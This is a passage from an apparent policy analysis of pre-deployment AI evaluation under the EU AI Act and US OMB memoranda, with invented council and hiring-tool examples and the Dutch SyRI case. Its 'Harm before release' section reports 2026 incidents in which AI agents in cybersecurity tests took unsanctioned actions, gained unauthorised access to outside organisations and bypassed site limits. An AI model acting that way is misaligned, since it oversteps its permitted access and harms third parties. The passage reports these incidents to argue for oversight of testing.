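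If a shop used the same software on its customers, this ban would not apply, and the system would be classed as high-risk. Caso (2025), in *In the name of security (against science)*, calls the narrow ban a dangerous reversal of the precautionary principle, given what lawmakers wrote about the science. He has a point, because a customer's face is no easier to read than an employee's. The customers' protection would depend on the test of fitness, but the provider chooses the measures for that test and might well choose agreement with raters. The exception for safety has the same weakness. An employer may lawfully aim to detect panic in crane operators, but that aim is not evidence that the software can detect panic.

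### A purpose that nobody evaluated

Now suppose the council buys a general-purpose assistant and evaluates it for drafting letters and summarising reports. Months later, its housing officers, who have a backlog, start pasting in benefit claims and asking whether the applicant qualifies, without any manager's approval. The assistant may write excellent letters and still misread the rules on part-time earnings. Kalkar and colleagues argue that an evaluator's findings should apply only to the uses and conditions on record. By that standard, the council has not evaluated its assistant for deciding claims.

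Deciding who is eligible for public benefits is a high-risk use under the AI Act. According to the European Commission's *Article 25* page, anyone who changes the purpose of a system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of a provider. The council would then have to test the assistant, document it and complete a conformity assessment, even though it only bought a subscription. The original provider would no longer count as the provider of that particular system, but it would still have to supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give the council access for testing. However, it owes none of this if it clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. Vendors have an incentive to include such a statement, which could leave the council with little of the information it needs to fulfil its duties.

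However, if the vendor advertised the assistant for every kind of office work and did not consistently rule out benefit decisions, then under the Commission's draft guidelines those decisions were part of its purpose from the beginning. The assistant would have been high-risk when the council bought it, the vendor would be its provider, and the council would presumably remain a deployer.

It is also unclear how much staff have to do before they change a system's purpose. CERRE gives the example of HR employees who rank job candidates by hand but use a general assistant to summarise CVs or compare candidates' skills. It doubts that this should make their employer a provider, since a low threshold would turn many ordinary offices into providers. Apple and Microsoft, which both sell general-purpose AI, are among the members that supported the paper's series, though CERRE says its authors work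 independently. CERRE's concern is reasonable, but a high threshold would leave people without protection whenever staff adopted a new use informally. The housing officers are a clearer case because they ask the assistant for the decision itself. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

AI agents make this even harder. An agent with access to the council's files might begin sorting claims as a step in a larger task, even though no officer chose that use. CERRE considers Article 25 poorly suited to such cases because it is written for cases where somebody changed the purpose.

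The Act's rules for these uses apply only from December 2027, but the GDPR already offers some protection. An organisation has to review its data protection assessment when the risk changes, and deciding claims is riskier than drafting letters. The organisation can only do this review if its managers know what their staff are doing.

A system's purpose can also change from one high-risk use to another. In another of CERRE's examples, a retailer buys a tool whose provider assessed it for ranking applicants to entry-level shop jobs. The HR department later feeds it attendance records and performance reviews to choose existing employees for promotion, and adds video analysis for job candidates. CERRE thinks these changes would probably require a new conformity assessment. It is less certain that one would be required if the retailer only extended the tool to every job it advertises, although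 a test on applicants for shop jobs provides little evidence of how well the tool ranks applicants for accounting jobs.

Ferrario treats such cases as a problem of identity, asking when a changed system is still the one that was assessed. Drawing on the philosophy of artefacts, he answers that a system remains the same if it keeps its function, the requirements for working properly in its setting, and the degree to which it meets them. Similarly, under the Act, a high-risk system whose purpose changes counts as new and needs a new assessment. Technical updates can have the same effect. Ferrario acknowledges that general-purpose assistants are hard to fit into his account. An assistant generates text from prompts whether it is writing a letter or judging a claim, so its technical function stays the same even when its role in people's lives changes. He therefore wants providers to document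 practical uses and social roles as well. He has not tested this conceptual proposal on real compliance files.

The same reasoning applies to two copies of a system in use at the same time. Suppose the council evaluates its assistant for benefit claims, and a second council nearby with the same software wants to rely on the result. Ferrario finds no criterion in the Act for deciding whether the second council may do so. On his account, the two systems would have to match in purpose, requirements and measured performance. If the second council's town has many seasonal workers with irregular earnings, the assistant might make more mistakes there, and the second council would need its own evaluation.

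## Weighing benefits against risks

An evaluator who knows what a system is for must also find out whom it will help, whom it may harm and whether the help justifies the harm. Few binding rules require all of this. Of the six texts compared earlier, only the Universal Guidelines, the UNESCO Recommendation and Google's principles mention benefits as well as risks, and none of them is binding. Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must show that the system serves its intended purpose, but does not have to show that anyone will benefit from it.

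US federal agencies are an exception. In March 2024, the White House Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), required them to write down the benefits they expected from AI that affects people's rights or safety. The office's replacement memorandum, M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), keeps this requirement.

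Lawmakers may concentrate on risks because companies advertise benefits even when no law requires it. But an evaluator who never checks whether an advertised benefit is real may approve a system that exposes people to a small risk without benefiting them.

### What counts as a risk

The AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, but does not prescribe a formula for combining them. The simplest way is to multiply. If an AI system that handles welfare claims has a 1-in-1,000 chance of costing a claimant €5,000 and a 1-in-2 chance of costing her €10, each risk comes to €5 on average. But losing €5,000 could mean eviction, so an evaluator may reasonably treat the rare loss as the worse one.

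The EU AI Act gives some guidance on severity. Under Article 7, when the European Commission considers adding a use to the high-risk list, it must consider how intense the harm could be, how many people it could affect and whether it would fall disproportionately on one group. It must also consider whether people can opt out, whether they are in a weak position compared with the deployer, and whether the outcome is easily reversible. Harm to health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easily reversible. These criteria are for the Commission, but an evaluator of a single system could use them too.

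The Office of Management and Budget defined risk in 2024 by listing what could go wrong with a decision, without mentioning probability. The list included efficacy, so a tool that did not work counted as a risk. The three texts also differ in the harms they cover.

| Harm to | AI Act, Article 9 | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health and safety | Yes | Yes, including mental health and harassment | Yes |
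| Individual rights | Fundamental rights | Civil rights, civil liberties, privacy, equal opportunities | Civil rights, civil liberties, privacy |
| Groups | Under-18s and other vulnerable groups | Unequal performance across demographic groups; underserved communities | Unlawful discrimination |
| Society at large | Not named separately | Environment and critical infrastructure; also democratic values and market competition where relevant | Critical infrastructure and public safety |

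Harm to society is the hardest to assess, because one system may contribute only a little to it. If a council's fraud software frightens some eligible people out of claiming benefits, the council will have no record of them. The total effect could be large if fifty councils use similar software, but no single council's evaluation would show it.

### Three rules for deciding

In M-24-10, the Office of Management and Budget said that agencies "should not use the AI" unless its benefits meaningfully outweighed its risks. It told them to document the expected benefit, if possible with figures for improvements such as shorter waiting times or lower costs.

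"Should" is weaker than "must", which the office used for many other duties in the memorandum. A later passage partly made up for this by saying that reviewers who had not been directly involved in developing the system "must" check the paperwork to ensure that the system's "expected benefits outweigh its potential risks". But this passage left out "meaningfully", so a reviewer could have passed a system whose benefits only slightly outweighed its risks.

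M-24-10 also set limits that no benefit could override. An agency had to stop using AI for its decisions if it could not adequately reduce a risk of unlawful discrimination. It also had to stop if the risks to rights or safety stayed above "an acceptable level". Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to comply, and the office replaced the memorandum on 3 April 2025, so the full set of rules was in effect for about four months.

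An acceptability rule bars a system whose remaining risk is too high, however useful the system is. The leading example is Article 9 of the AI Act. A provider first identifies the risks of using the system as intended and of misuse that it can reasonably foresee. It then reduces these risks through design as far as is technically feasible, adds controls for those that design cannot remove, and gives deployers information and, where appropriate, training. The European Commission's text requires that the risk left after these safeguards, called the residual risk, "is judged to be acceptable", both for each hazard and for the system as a whole. The article does not specify how much risk is acceptable or who decides, though in practice the provider will judge first.

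Article 9 does not mention benefits, although the law the Commission modelled it on does. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) traces the wording of the first draft to the EU's rules for medical devices, which require manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible "without adversely affecting the benefit–risk ratio". The Commission borrowed the duty to reduce risks but left out the ratio. The European Parliament then proposed that providers weigh their safety measures against the system's potential benefits, and that residual risk be "reasonably judged" acceptable, but the final article includes neither change.

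Lawyers disagree about whether "acceptable" still leaves room for benefits. Teichmann (2026), in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, reads Article 9 as a version of "as low as reasonably practicable", a standard from industrial safety. On this reading, a provider has to keep reducing risk until the burden of a further improvement would be grossly disproportionate to what it achieves. This weighs a safety measure's burden against the harm it prevents, not a whole system's benefits against its risks. Teichmann adds that society tolerates the remaining risk because the system is useful, but Article 9 contains no test of that usefulness.

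Providers will probably weigh costs and benefits whatever the article means. Fraser and Bello y Villarino report that when the Commission insisted that makers of medical devices reduce risks without regard to economic considerations, some consultants advised their clients to put the economic analysis in a separate document. Article 7 does explicitly require the Commission to consider the size and likelihood of a system's benefits before it adds a use to the high-risk list. EU lawmakers therefore expect the Commission to weigh benefits for a whole category of systems, but they do not clearly expect anyone to do so for an individual product.

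The Office of Management and Budget's M-25-21 requires an agency to document the benefits and risks of using AI, and an official to sign to accept the risk. The agency must compare the benefits with its existing processes and consider the effects of not using AI as well as of using it. But none of the minimum practices requires the benefits to be greater than the risks, so an official could sign an assessment showing that the harms plainly exceed the benefits and still have followed the assessment procedure.

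The independent reviewer has also lost influence. Under M-24-10, the reviewer had to check that the benefits outweighed the risks. Now the reviewer identifies "potential concerns or gaps", and the agency passes any comments to the person who signs. The Office of Management and Budget encourages agencies to choose signers who are accountable for what the AI is meant to achieve. These officials probably understand the system's value best, but they also have the most to gain from deploying it.

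M-25-21 sets one limit on the risks that officials can accept. Agencies must stop using high-impact AI "if proper risk mitigation is not possible", though the memo does not define "proper". An official's signature also makes it clear whom to question if something goes wrong. This makes the policy more like a general accountability clause, although the agency must still complete the evaluation before it deploys the system.

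In their pure forms, the three rules give different answers for the same system:

| System | Balancing rule | Acceptability rule | Signature rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk, even higher benefit | Permitted | Forbidden | Permitted if an official signs |
| Very low risk, no benefit | Forbidden | Permitted | Permitted if an official signs |
| High risk, little benefit | Forbidden | Forbidden | Permitted if an official signs |
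| Low risk, high benefit, but no official will sign | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |

M-24-10 required agencies to weigh benefits against risks but also imposed fixed limits. Both memoranda let an agency's chief AI officer waive individual requirements. Companies that release powerful general-purpose models also decide how much risk to accept, often using thresholds they wrote themselves.

### An invented fraud-screening tool

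In an invented example, a council builds a tool that screens housing benefit claims and stops payment on suspicious ones until an official has reviewed them. Of every 10,000 claims, 200 are fraudulent. Staff currently use rules of thumb to choose which claims to check. The council estimates that each fraud it catches saves €2,000, that an hour of staff time costs €40, and that an honest claimant whose payment stops loses the equivalent of €1,000 through late rent, borrowing and worry.

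| Per 10,000 claims | No screening | Existing checks | Tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff hours | 0 | 1,500 | 600 |
| Frauds caught | 0 | 60 | 120 |
| Honest people wrongly stopped | 0 | 150 | 280 |
| Council's gain after staff costs | €0 | €60,000 | €216,000 |
| Honest claimants' loss | €0 | €150,000 | €280,000 |
| Balance | €0 | −€90,000 | −€64,000 |

Compared with the existing checks, the tool saves 900 hours and catches 60 more frauds, which together are worth €156,000 to the council. It also stops payments to 130 more honest people, who lose €130,000 in total. The benefits exceed the losses by €26,000, so the tool passes a balancing rule, though a strict reviewer might doubt that they "meaningfully" outweigh the risks. Compared with no screening, the tool fails because the losses exceed the benefits by €64,000.

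Both results are correct. The tool improves on the existing checks, but those checks already did more harm than good. If the council followed M-25-21 and compared the tool only with its existing process, it might never notice this. A baseline of no screening is also flawed, because more people would probably cheat if the council stopped checking. If the tool deterred just 32 further frauds worth €2,000 each, the €64,000 deficit would disappear.

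The result also depends on who bears the loss. The council gets the money, while claimants lose out when the tool makes mistakes, and €1,000 matters far more to a household on housing benefit than to a council. If the evaluator counts every euro that claimants lose as €1.50, the additional harm rises to €195,000, and the tool fails even when compared with the existing checks.

Some claimants also face a much higher risk of a mistake than others. Suppose that 980 of the 9,800 honest claims come from people with two jobs, whose irregular earnings the tool treats as suspicious, and that these people account for 196 of the 280 mistakes. One in five of them would lose payments, compared with fewer than one in a hundred of the other honest claimants. The total loss would be €280,000 even if the mistakes were spread evenly, so an evaluator who looked only at the total would miss this difference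 in risk.

An acceptability rule could catch it. If the council had decided in advance that it would not wrongly stop more than 1% of honest claimants in any large group, the tool would fail whatever the baseline and however many more frauds it caught. The council would have to change the design, for example by continuing to pay people while staff checked their claims. A mistake might then cost an honest claimant €50 in inconvenience, and the total loss would fall from €280,000 to €14,000, although the council would pay some fraudsters for a few weeks longer. Under a balancing rule alone, the council would have had little reason to look for this solution once the tool had outperformed the existing checks.

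Under a signature rule, the head of the benefits department could see all these figures and launch the original tool anyway. She could also refuse to sign because of the people with two jobs, even though the benefits outweighed the risks compared with existing practice.

### Whether benefits and harms can be weighed

Weighing benefits against risks before deployment only makes sense if someone can estimate the benefits that early. A trial can show within weeks how many hours a tool saves, but rare harms take longer to appear, so a trial can make a system look better than it is. For example, if nobody is evicted during a trial with 1,000 claimants, the true eviction rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000 at the usual 95% confidence level.

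Forecasts of benefits can go wrong too, as the UK's Department for Work and Pensions found with its housing benefit software. In 2024 the Office of Management and Budget wanted agencies to choose measures they could check again after deployment, and told them not to use AI if their tests failed to demonstrate the expected benefits. Early estimates are often good enough to reject a worthless system, but a margin like the council's €26,000 is too narrow to rely on.

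Weighing also assumes that benefits and harms are comparable. In the example, the comparison depends on valuing a wrongly stopped payment at €1,000. No market sets that price, so whoever chooses it can largely determine the result. The law is little help because the AI Act, as Teichmann notes, has no numerical threshold for how much bias or intrusion is acceptable.

The council can reduce this problem by calculating how much harm each mistake would have to do to change the verdict. Compared with the existing checks, the tool brings a benefit of €156,000 but makes 130 more mistakes, so it fails if each mistake does more than €1,200 of harm. The council then only has to decide whether the harm is above or below that figure, and it can ask people who have had their payments stopped. Fraser and Bello y Villarino argue that affected people and regulators should have a say in such judgements because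 they depend on values as well as evidence. Some people will still deny that the harm of being treated as a fraud suspect can be measured in money.

The hardest assumption to defend is that gains to some people can make up for losses to others. In medicine, the patient who risks the side effects is usually the one who may recover, and she can refuse the treatment. Housing benefit claimants cannot refuse the screening, and most of the gain goes to the council. Economists sometimes answer that a policy is worthwhile if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers. The council could actually pay that compensation. If it paid €1,000 to each of the 130 additional people, it would still be €26,000 better off than with its existing checks, and by its own estimate no honest claimant would be worse off.

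Few organisations plan such payments before they launch a system. M-24-10 set a fixed limit on unlawful discrimination, so an agency could not justify at least this harm by pointing to other people's gains.

### SyRI and the "fair balance" test

Some critics object to any weighing where fundamental rights are at stake. They argue that if a government may violate a person's rights whenever enough other people benefit, those rights do not protect her when she most needs them. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin compared rights to trump cards because they override ordinary arguments about the general good. Courts usually still weigh rights against benefits, as one did in a Dutch case about a fraud-screening system.

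The system, SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie), linked files from different public bodies, drawing on up to 17 categories of personal data. Its risk model awarded points for suspicious combinations, and a score above a set threshold could lead to a risk report, which officials could keep for two years. The government kept the model and its indicators secret, and the law did not require officials to tell people about the reports on them. Several civil society groups sued the state.

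The Hague District Court (2020) decided the SyRI case under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. A government may interfere with private life if this is necessary in a democratic society and strikes a "fair balance" between the purpose and the intrusion. The purpose therefore counted in SyRI's favour. The judges accepted that fraud was a serious problem, citing uncontested figures of €153 million in social security fraud and €500 million to €1 billion in welfare fraud. The claimants argued that SyRI's projects had achieved nothing, but the judges held that the state did not have to show beforehand that the system was effective.

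The government lost the SyRI case because nobody outside it could check the system. The judges could not see how the model worked or how officials had validated its indicators. The government had used SyRI only in what it called problem districts, and the judges saw a risk of links based on bias, for example against poorer people or those with an immigration background. Without information about the model, they could not tell whether the safeguards dealt with that risk. They concluded that the legislation was not transparent and verifiable enough to strike a fair balance, and declared that it had no binding effect. In its summary, *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, The Hague District Court stressed that the state has "a special responsibility when applying new technologies".

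The case gives only limited support to the view that rights rule out weighing. The court held that the state could not justify the intrusion when others were unable to examine the system. It did not hold that linking people's files was wrong no matter how much fraud it prevented. A government that published its model, tested it for bias and told people about their risk reports might have won.

The court was less demanding about benefits. The €153 million was an estimate of fraud in the social security system, whereas the benefit of SyRI was the part of that fraud it would have prevented. In the invented example, the 200 frauds would cost the council €400,000, but the tool catches only 120 of them, worth €240,000. Under M-24-10, agencies were to provide an estimate more like the second figure or, if they could not quantify the benefit, a qualitative analysis pointing to a positive outcome.

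The court may also have considered too few harms. *The Dutch SyRI Case*, published on the IACL-AIDC Blog by an association of constitutional lawyers, points out that the case also concerned the right to social security and the discrimination and stigma that people on benefits face. An evaluator who treated SyRI purely as a privacy problem would have underestimated the harm it could do to them.

People who favour weighing benefits against risks argue, in response to the rights-based objection, that rejecting a system can also hurt people. For example, nurses at a hospital might overlook 5 of every 1,000 urgent cases, while new software would overlook 2. If the hospital considers anything above 1 in 1,000 unacceptable, it will reject the software, and the nurses will go on overlooking 5. The software's risk file will not count the three additional patients per 1,000 whom it would have caught.

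EU lawmakers accepted this reasoning for live facial recognition, which the AI Act bans police from using in public places, with a few exceptions. According to Mishcon de Reya's copy of Article 5, a decision to use an exception must take into account both the seriousness, probability and scale of the harm "if the system were not used" and the consequences of using it for the rights and freedoms of everyone concerned.

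The reply is most persuasive when the people at risk are also the ones who stand to benefit, as in the hospital. It is much less persuasive for the council's tool, because honest claimants gain little when the council catches someone else's fraud. Even in the hospital, a better average would not excuse software that missed most of the urgent cases in one ethnic group. The hospital would have to fix that fault, or keep nurses in charge of those patients, before counting the lives saved elsewhere in the software's favour.

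## What counts as before deployment

Laws and policies set different deadlines for pre-deployment evaluation. Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system has to complete the conformity assessment before it places the system on the market or puts it into service. A provider places a system on the market when it first supplies the system for distribution or use in the EU as part of its business, even free of charge. It puts a system into service when it supplies the system directly to a deployer for first use, or starts using it itself, for the intended purpose.

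Under the EU AI Act, deployers have later deadlines than providers. Public bodies and some companies must assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. In M-25-21, the Office of Management and Budget tells US agencies to test and assess high-impact AI before "deploying" it but does not define the word. Developers of large language models often treat public release, when anyone can sign up, as deployment.

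### One bias test, five deadlines

Suppose the software firm finishes a bias test of its hiring tool on 20 April 2028. Whether the test is on time depends on which event counts as deployment.

| Event | Date in 2028 | The test is |
|---|---|---|
| The firm starts choosing its own staff with the tool (internal use) | 1 February | Late |
| The firm sells the tool to its first customer, a hotel group (placing on the market) | 1 March | Late |
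| The supermarket chain tries the tool in three shops (pilot) | 1 May | On time |
| The chain uses it in all its shops (full use by a deployer) | 1 June | On time |
| The firm lets any business sign up online (public release) | 1 July | On time |

Somebody tested the tool before the supermarket chain used it on applicants, but not before the hotel group turned people down in March. If the firm needed the test for its conformity assessment, it broke the AI Act on 1 February, because using a system for its own recruitment counts as putting it into service.

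If the deadline is the first sale, a regulator can usually establish the date, and one good test protects the applicants of every later customer. But the firm has to test with the data it has, which may not represent the people who apply to a supermarket. A deadline at first use brings the evaluation closer to real conditions, but a firm with forty customers would need forty evaluations, many of them done by people who have never tested software. Public release is a poor deadline for a product like this one, since a firm that sells only by contract might never release it publicly.

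Internal use is the easiest form of deployment to overlook. The AI Act covers companies that use their own high-risk systems, but its duties for general-purpose models mostly begin when the provider places the model on the market. According to one of the Act's recitals (explanatory passages before the articles), those duties do not apply to a model that a company uses only for internal processes, as long as those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A developer could therefore use a powerful model in its own research for months before any deadline.

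### Pilots and staged releases

A pilot can affect real people before the evaluation is complete. For example, a US agency might try software on disability claims in one office for three months, influencing the decisions that 2,000 people receive. M-25-21 exempts such a pilot from its minimum practices, including the impact assessment, on four conditions. The pilot must be limited in scale and duration, and the agency's chief AI officer must certify it and record the certification centrally. People who may interact with the AI must be able to opt in and out "when possible", with enough notice to make an informed decision. The agency must also apply the minimum practices where practicable.

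The memorandum does not limit how many people a pilot can include or how many months it can last, so an agency could describe a year-long trial in several states as "limited". Agencies must publish summaries of their waivers, but that requirement does not mention pilot certifications, so people in a pilot might never learn that they were in one.

Some exemption makes sense because evaluators need evidence from real conditions, and an agency can't get that evidence without trying the system. The AI Act deals with the same problem more strictly. A provider that wants to test a high-risk recruitment or benefits system in real conditions before selling it needs approval from a national authority, though the test normally counts as approved if the authority doesn't respond within 30 days. The test may last up to six months, with one possible extension of up to another six. Participants normally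 have to consent, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions.

The agency could also run the software alongside its staff without showing them the results. After three months it could compare the software's answers with theirs on all 2,000 claims, without having exposed any claimant to the software's mistakes. This method can't show how staff will behave once they see the software's advice, so the agency might still need a small pilot, but it would know much more before starting one.

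Companies sometimes release a system in stages. OpenAI released its GPT-2 language model in four sizes between February and November 2019, and watched for misuse before releasing each larger one. If deployment means release to everyone, the earlier stages count as part of the evaluation, which can continue until the last stage. Under the AI Act, deployment starts much earlier, because a "beta" version for a few business customers is already on the market. The Act's approach seems better for a hiring tool, because an applicant rejected by a beta version still loses the job.

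### Updates to a system in use

Software also changes after deployment, sometimes without the deployer's knowledge. The company that supplies the hiring tool's language model might replace the model overnight, and the supermarket's recruiters would see the same screens but with different applicants ranked at the top.

The AI Act and M-25-21 use similar terms for changes that call for a new evaluation, but define those terms differently. In the Act, a "substantial modification" is a change that the provider did not plan for in its first conformity assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. In M-25-21, a "significant modification" is an update to an AI application, or to the conditions of its use, that meaningfully alters its impact and makes earlier evaluations, training or documentation misleading.

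Suppose the new language model ranks applicants over 50 much lower than the old one did. For a federal agency using the tool, this would be a significant modification, because the results of its old bias test are no longer accurate. Under the AI Act, the software firm might argue that it had planned for new language models in its original file. It would still have to keep the tool compliant, but it might avoid a new conformity assessment. The American definition fits the purpose of evaluation better, but the European one gives providers more certainty and a reason to plan for updates in advance.

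Neither definition helps if nobody notices the change. The supermarket could keep 500 old CVs and run them through the tool every month. If the shortlist changed by more than an agreed amount, the supermarket would ask the firm what had happened and would repeat the bias test. It should compare each shortlist with the one from the originally evaluated version, not with last month's. Twelve updates that each replaced 2% of the shortlist would all look harmless, but together they could replace almost a quarter of it.

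### Systems older than the law

When a new requirement takes effect, systems already in use can no longer be evaluated before deployment, but a law can make their owners evaluate them or stop using them. M-25-21 covers existing AI as well as new AI. Agencies had a year, until 3 April 2026, to document that their high-impact uses followed the minimum practices, and they must discontinue any use that does not.

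EU lawmakers were more lenient. Under Article 111 of the AI Act, a high-risk system that was on the market or in service before the starting date must meet the requirements only if its design later changes significantly. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the high-risk rules, clarifies that whether a system qualifies for this exemption depends on the date of its first copy. If the software firm sells one copy of its hiring tool in November 2027, it can still sell the same version in 2030 without a conformity assessment, but a rival that first sells an identical tool in January 2028 needs one.

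Firms therefore have a reason to rush to release products before the deadline and then avoid changing them. If correcting a bias requires a significant redesign, making it will subject the product to all the high-risk requirements, so the firm may prefer to keep the bias. It is also unclear whether small repairs end the exemption. One sentence of the regulation's explanation exempts later copies as long as the design "remains unchanged", but under another, only a significant change ends the exemption.

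The Act's bans still apply to old systems, and systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if nobody has changed them. The council's fraud-screening software could stay exempt until then, and the supermarket's hiring tool could stay exempt indefinitely. Companies bought these systems lawfully and already have experience with them, which is a fair argument for the exemption. But experience is a weak substitute for evaluation when nobody has measured the results, as with the British housing benefit claims that were flagged for three years, mostly by mistake.

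### The EU's revised calendar

The European Parliament approved the postponement on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The Council of the EU (2026), where ministers from the member states vote, approved it on 29 June.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, apart from those for high-risk systems |
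| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI that makes sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Requirements for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring and public benefits |
| 2 August 2028 | Requirements for high-risk AI in regulated products listed in Annex I, such as medical devices and lifts |
| 2 August 2030 | Requirements for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

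Lawmakers exempted industrial machinery from most of the Act's direct requirements and told the Commission to add corresponding requirements to the EU's machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028.

The European Union justified the delay mainly on the grounds that the technical standards were late and many countries had not yet set up the authorities that would supervise the rules. It argued that keeping the original date would have raised companies' costs considerably without making the rules effective. This argument is reasonable for evaluation in particular, because a provider that tests its system with its own method may have to repeat the work when the official method appears. Clancy (2026) reported in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that banks were among those who welcomed the extra time.

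Stan (2026) reports in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* that industry considers the EU's wider deregulation drive too slow, while digital-rights groups say it goes too far. In the legal commentary *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and argues that the changes are largely cosmetic, giving the EU more time without solving the problem.

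The more serious objection is that the delay, combined with Article 111's exemption for older systems, permanently reduces the number of systems that anyone has to evaluate. A hiring tool that first went on sale in September 2026 would have needed a conformity assessment under the old calendar, but now it may never need one. Lawmakers could have postponed the requirements and kept August 2026 as the cut-off for the exemption. Companies would have had the same sixteen months to prepare, and systems first sold in between would have had to comply from December 2027. Exempting those systems is hard to reconcile with the lawmakers' stated wish to simplify the rules without reducing protection.

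### Harm before release

Several incidents in 2026 contradicted the assumption behind all these deadlines that a system can do little damage before its deployment. According to the *Incident Report* of the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), between 25 and 28 July 2026 AI agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations during a cybersecurity test, in 10 of 122 runs. AISI discovered this on 28 July and stopped the test within about an hour. It found no resulting harm, but wrote that several of the actions had come close to causing it.

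Two days later Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) traced the incidents to 6 of the 141,006 test runs the company had reviewed. The earliest dated from April, so about three months passed before anyone noticed. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) accurately described the tests as "pre-deployment", although they had affected organisations outside Anthropic.

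In October, Anthropic reported further cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The actions occurred during everyday work inside the company as well as in tests, and some took place on US government agencies' websites. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal. According to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026), the company has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

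One of the models in the July disclosure was an internal research model that Anthropic did not plan to release, so a rule requiring evaluation by the time of public release would never have applied to it. Testing before release also made the incidents more likely, because the evaluators had switched off the filters that protect the public in order to measure what the models could do. Anthropic believes that the safeguards on its generally available models would have blocked the behaviour. A model may therefore be more dangerous for a short period before release than afterwards. The company says a model undergoes such testing first "precisely because we don't yet know what it is capable of".

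These incidents are few, and AISI warns that it cannot yet say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. The tests are still needed, because the alternative is to discover the same behaviour in a model that millions of people are using. But the incidents suggest that dangerous tests need their own deadline, separate from the one for deployment. Medicine has had such a deadline for decades. In the United States, a company must send its safety data and trial plan to the drug regulator before it gives a new medicine to the first human volunteer, years before it may sell anything. The AI Act, by contrast, mostly does not regulate research and testing before a system reaches the market. Its rules for tests in real conditions cover planned trials, and fit poorly when a supposedly sealed test reaches real systems by accident. Proposed waiting periods for the most capable models would cover some internal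 use, but not the tests themselves.

### The argument for evaluating first

The case for evaluation before use depends on the claims that some harms are permanent, that an evaluator can foresee them, that deployers will not look for them unless a rule requires it, and that waiting does less harm than it prevents.

Some harms are permanent. A tenant who loses her home after a false fraud alert may get her benefits back, but not her flat if someone else now lives there. It is hard to act early enough to prevent such harms. The British scholar David Collingridge described the dilemma in 1980. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not know what it will do. By the time they know, it is so embedded that changing it is slow and expensive. He favoured keeping technology easy to correct over relying on forecasts. A council that followed his advice would keep its old procedures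 running for a year after introducing a fraud detection system, and would phone people before stopping their payments.

This is good advice, but it also requires someone to review the plans before launch. If the council plans to dismiss the staff who check claims by hand, it will not be able to return to the old procedure, and an evaluator can point this out while the staff are still there.

The claim about foresight is the weakest of the four. Some problems are easy to predict, such as the bias against women in Amazon's recruitment tool, but others appear only once a system is in use. For example, applicants may discover after a few months which phrases improve their chances with a hiring tool, and have a chatbot add them to every CV. Tests on older CVs would not have shown how the tool handles the new ones. Even specialists can be surprised, as AISI was by the extent and severity of what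 its agents did.

The usual reply is to evaluate the system before deployment and keep monitoring it afterwards. The two depend on each other. If the tool wrongly rejected 4% of good applicants in the test and 9% half a year later, the supermarket knows something has changed. Without the earlier figure, 9% might look normal. Both the AI Act and M-25-21 require evaluation before deployment and monitoring after it. However, the European Union has dropped its plan for a compulsory template for providers' monitoring plans, and the Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027.

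Without a rule requiring evaluation, deployers might still look for problems to avoid liability for harm. The American economist Steven Shavell compared liability with safety regulation in 1984 and found conditions that favour each. Regulation works better when, for example, a start-up would go bankrupt before paying for the harm it caused, or rejected applicants would never learn enough to sue. But liability is cheaper to run, because courts get involved only after harm occurs, while regulation burdens careful companies as well as careless ones.

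Shavell's point about cost is a strong objection to evaluating every AI system. Suppose a country has 1,000 systems, each evaluation costs €50,000, and 10 of the systems would each cause €1 million of harm. Evaluating them all costs €50 million and prevents at most €10 million of harm. If officials can pick out the 100 riskiest systems, and these include 8 of the 10 harmful ones, evaluating only those costs €5 million and could prevent up to €8 million of harm. This invented example shows why most laws limit the requirement to high-risk uses. Shavell concluded that liability and regulation often work best together.

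The remaining claim, that waiting does less harm than it prevents, is true of only some systems. In the hospital example, nurses overlook 5 of every 1,000 urgent cases and the software would overlook 2. If the hospital sees 20,000 urgent cases a year, delaying the software for a three-month evaluation means 15 more overlooked patients, provided that the software works. But suppose there is a 1-in-10 chance that it has a hidden fault and would overlook 15 per 1,000. If the staff took a year to notice the fault, the software would overlook 200 more patients than the nurses would have.

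On average, the evaluation prevents 20 overlooked cases (10% of 200) and causes 13.5 (90% of 15), so it is worth doing. If it took six months, it would cause 27 cases, and the hospital should not wait. If good monitoring could expose the fault within a month, the evaluation would prevent fewer than 2 cases, and the hospital would do better to start at once and monitor closely.

Monitoring can therefore replace part of a slow evaluation where mistakes soon become visible and the system can be switched off. Hiring is different because the supermarket will never learn that the tool wrongly rejected a good applicant, who goes to work somewhere else. The supermarket also loses little by reading CVs the old way for another three months.

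## Impact assessments

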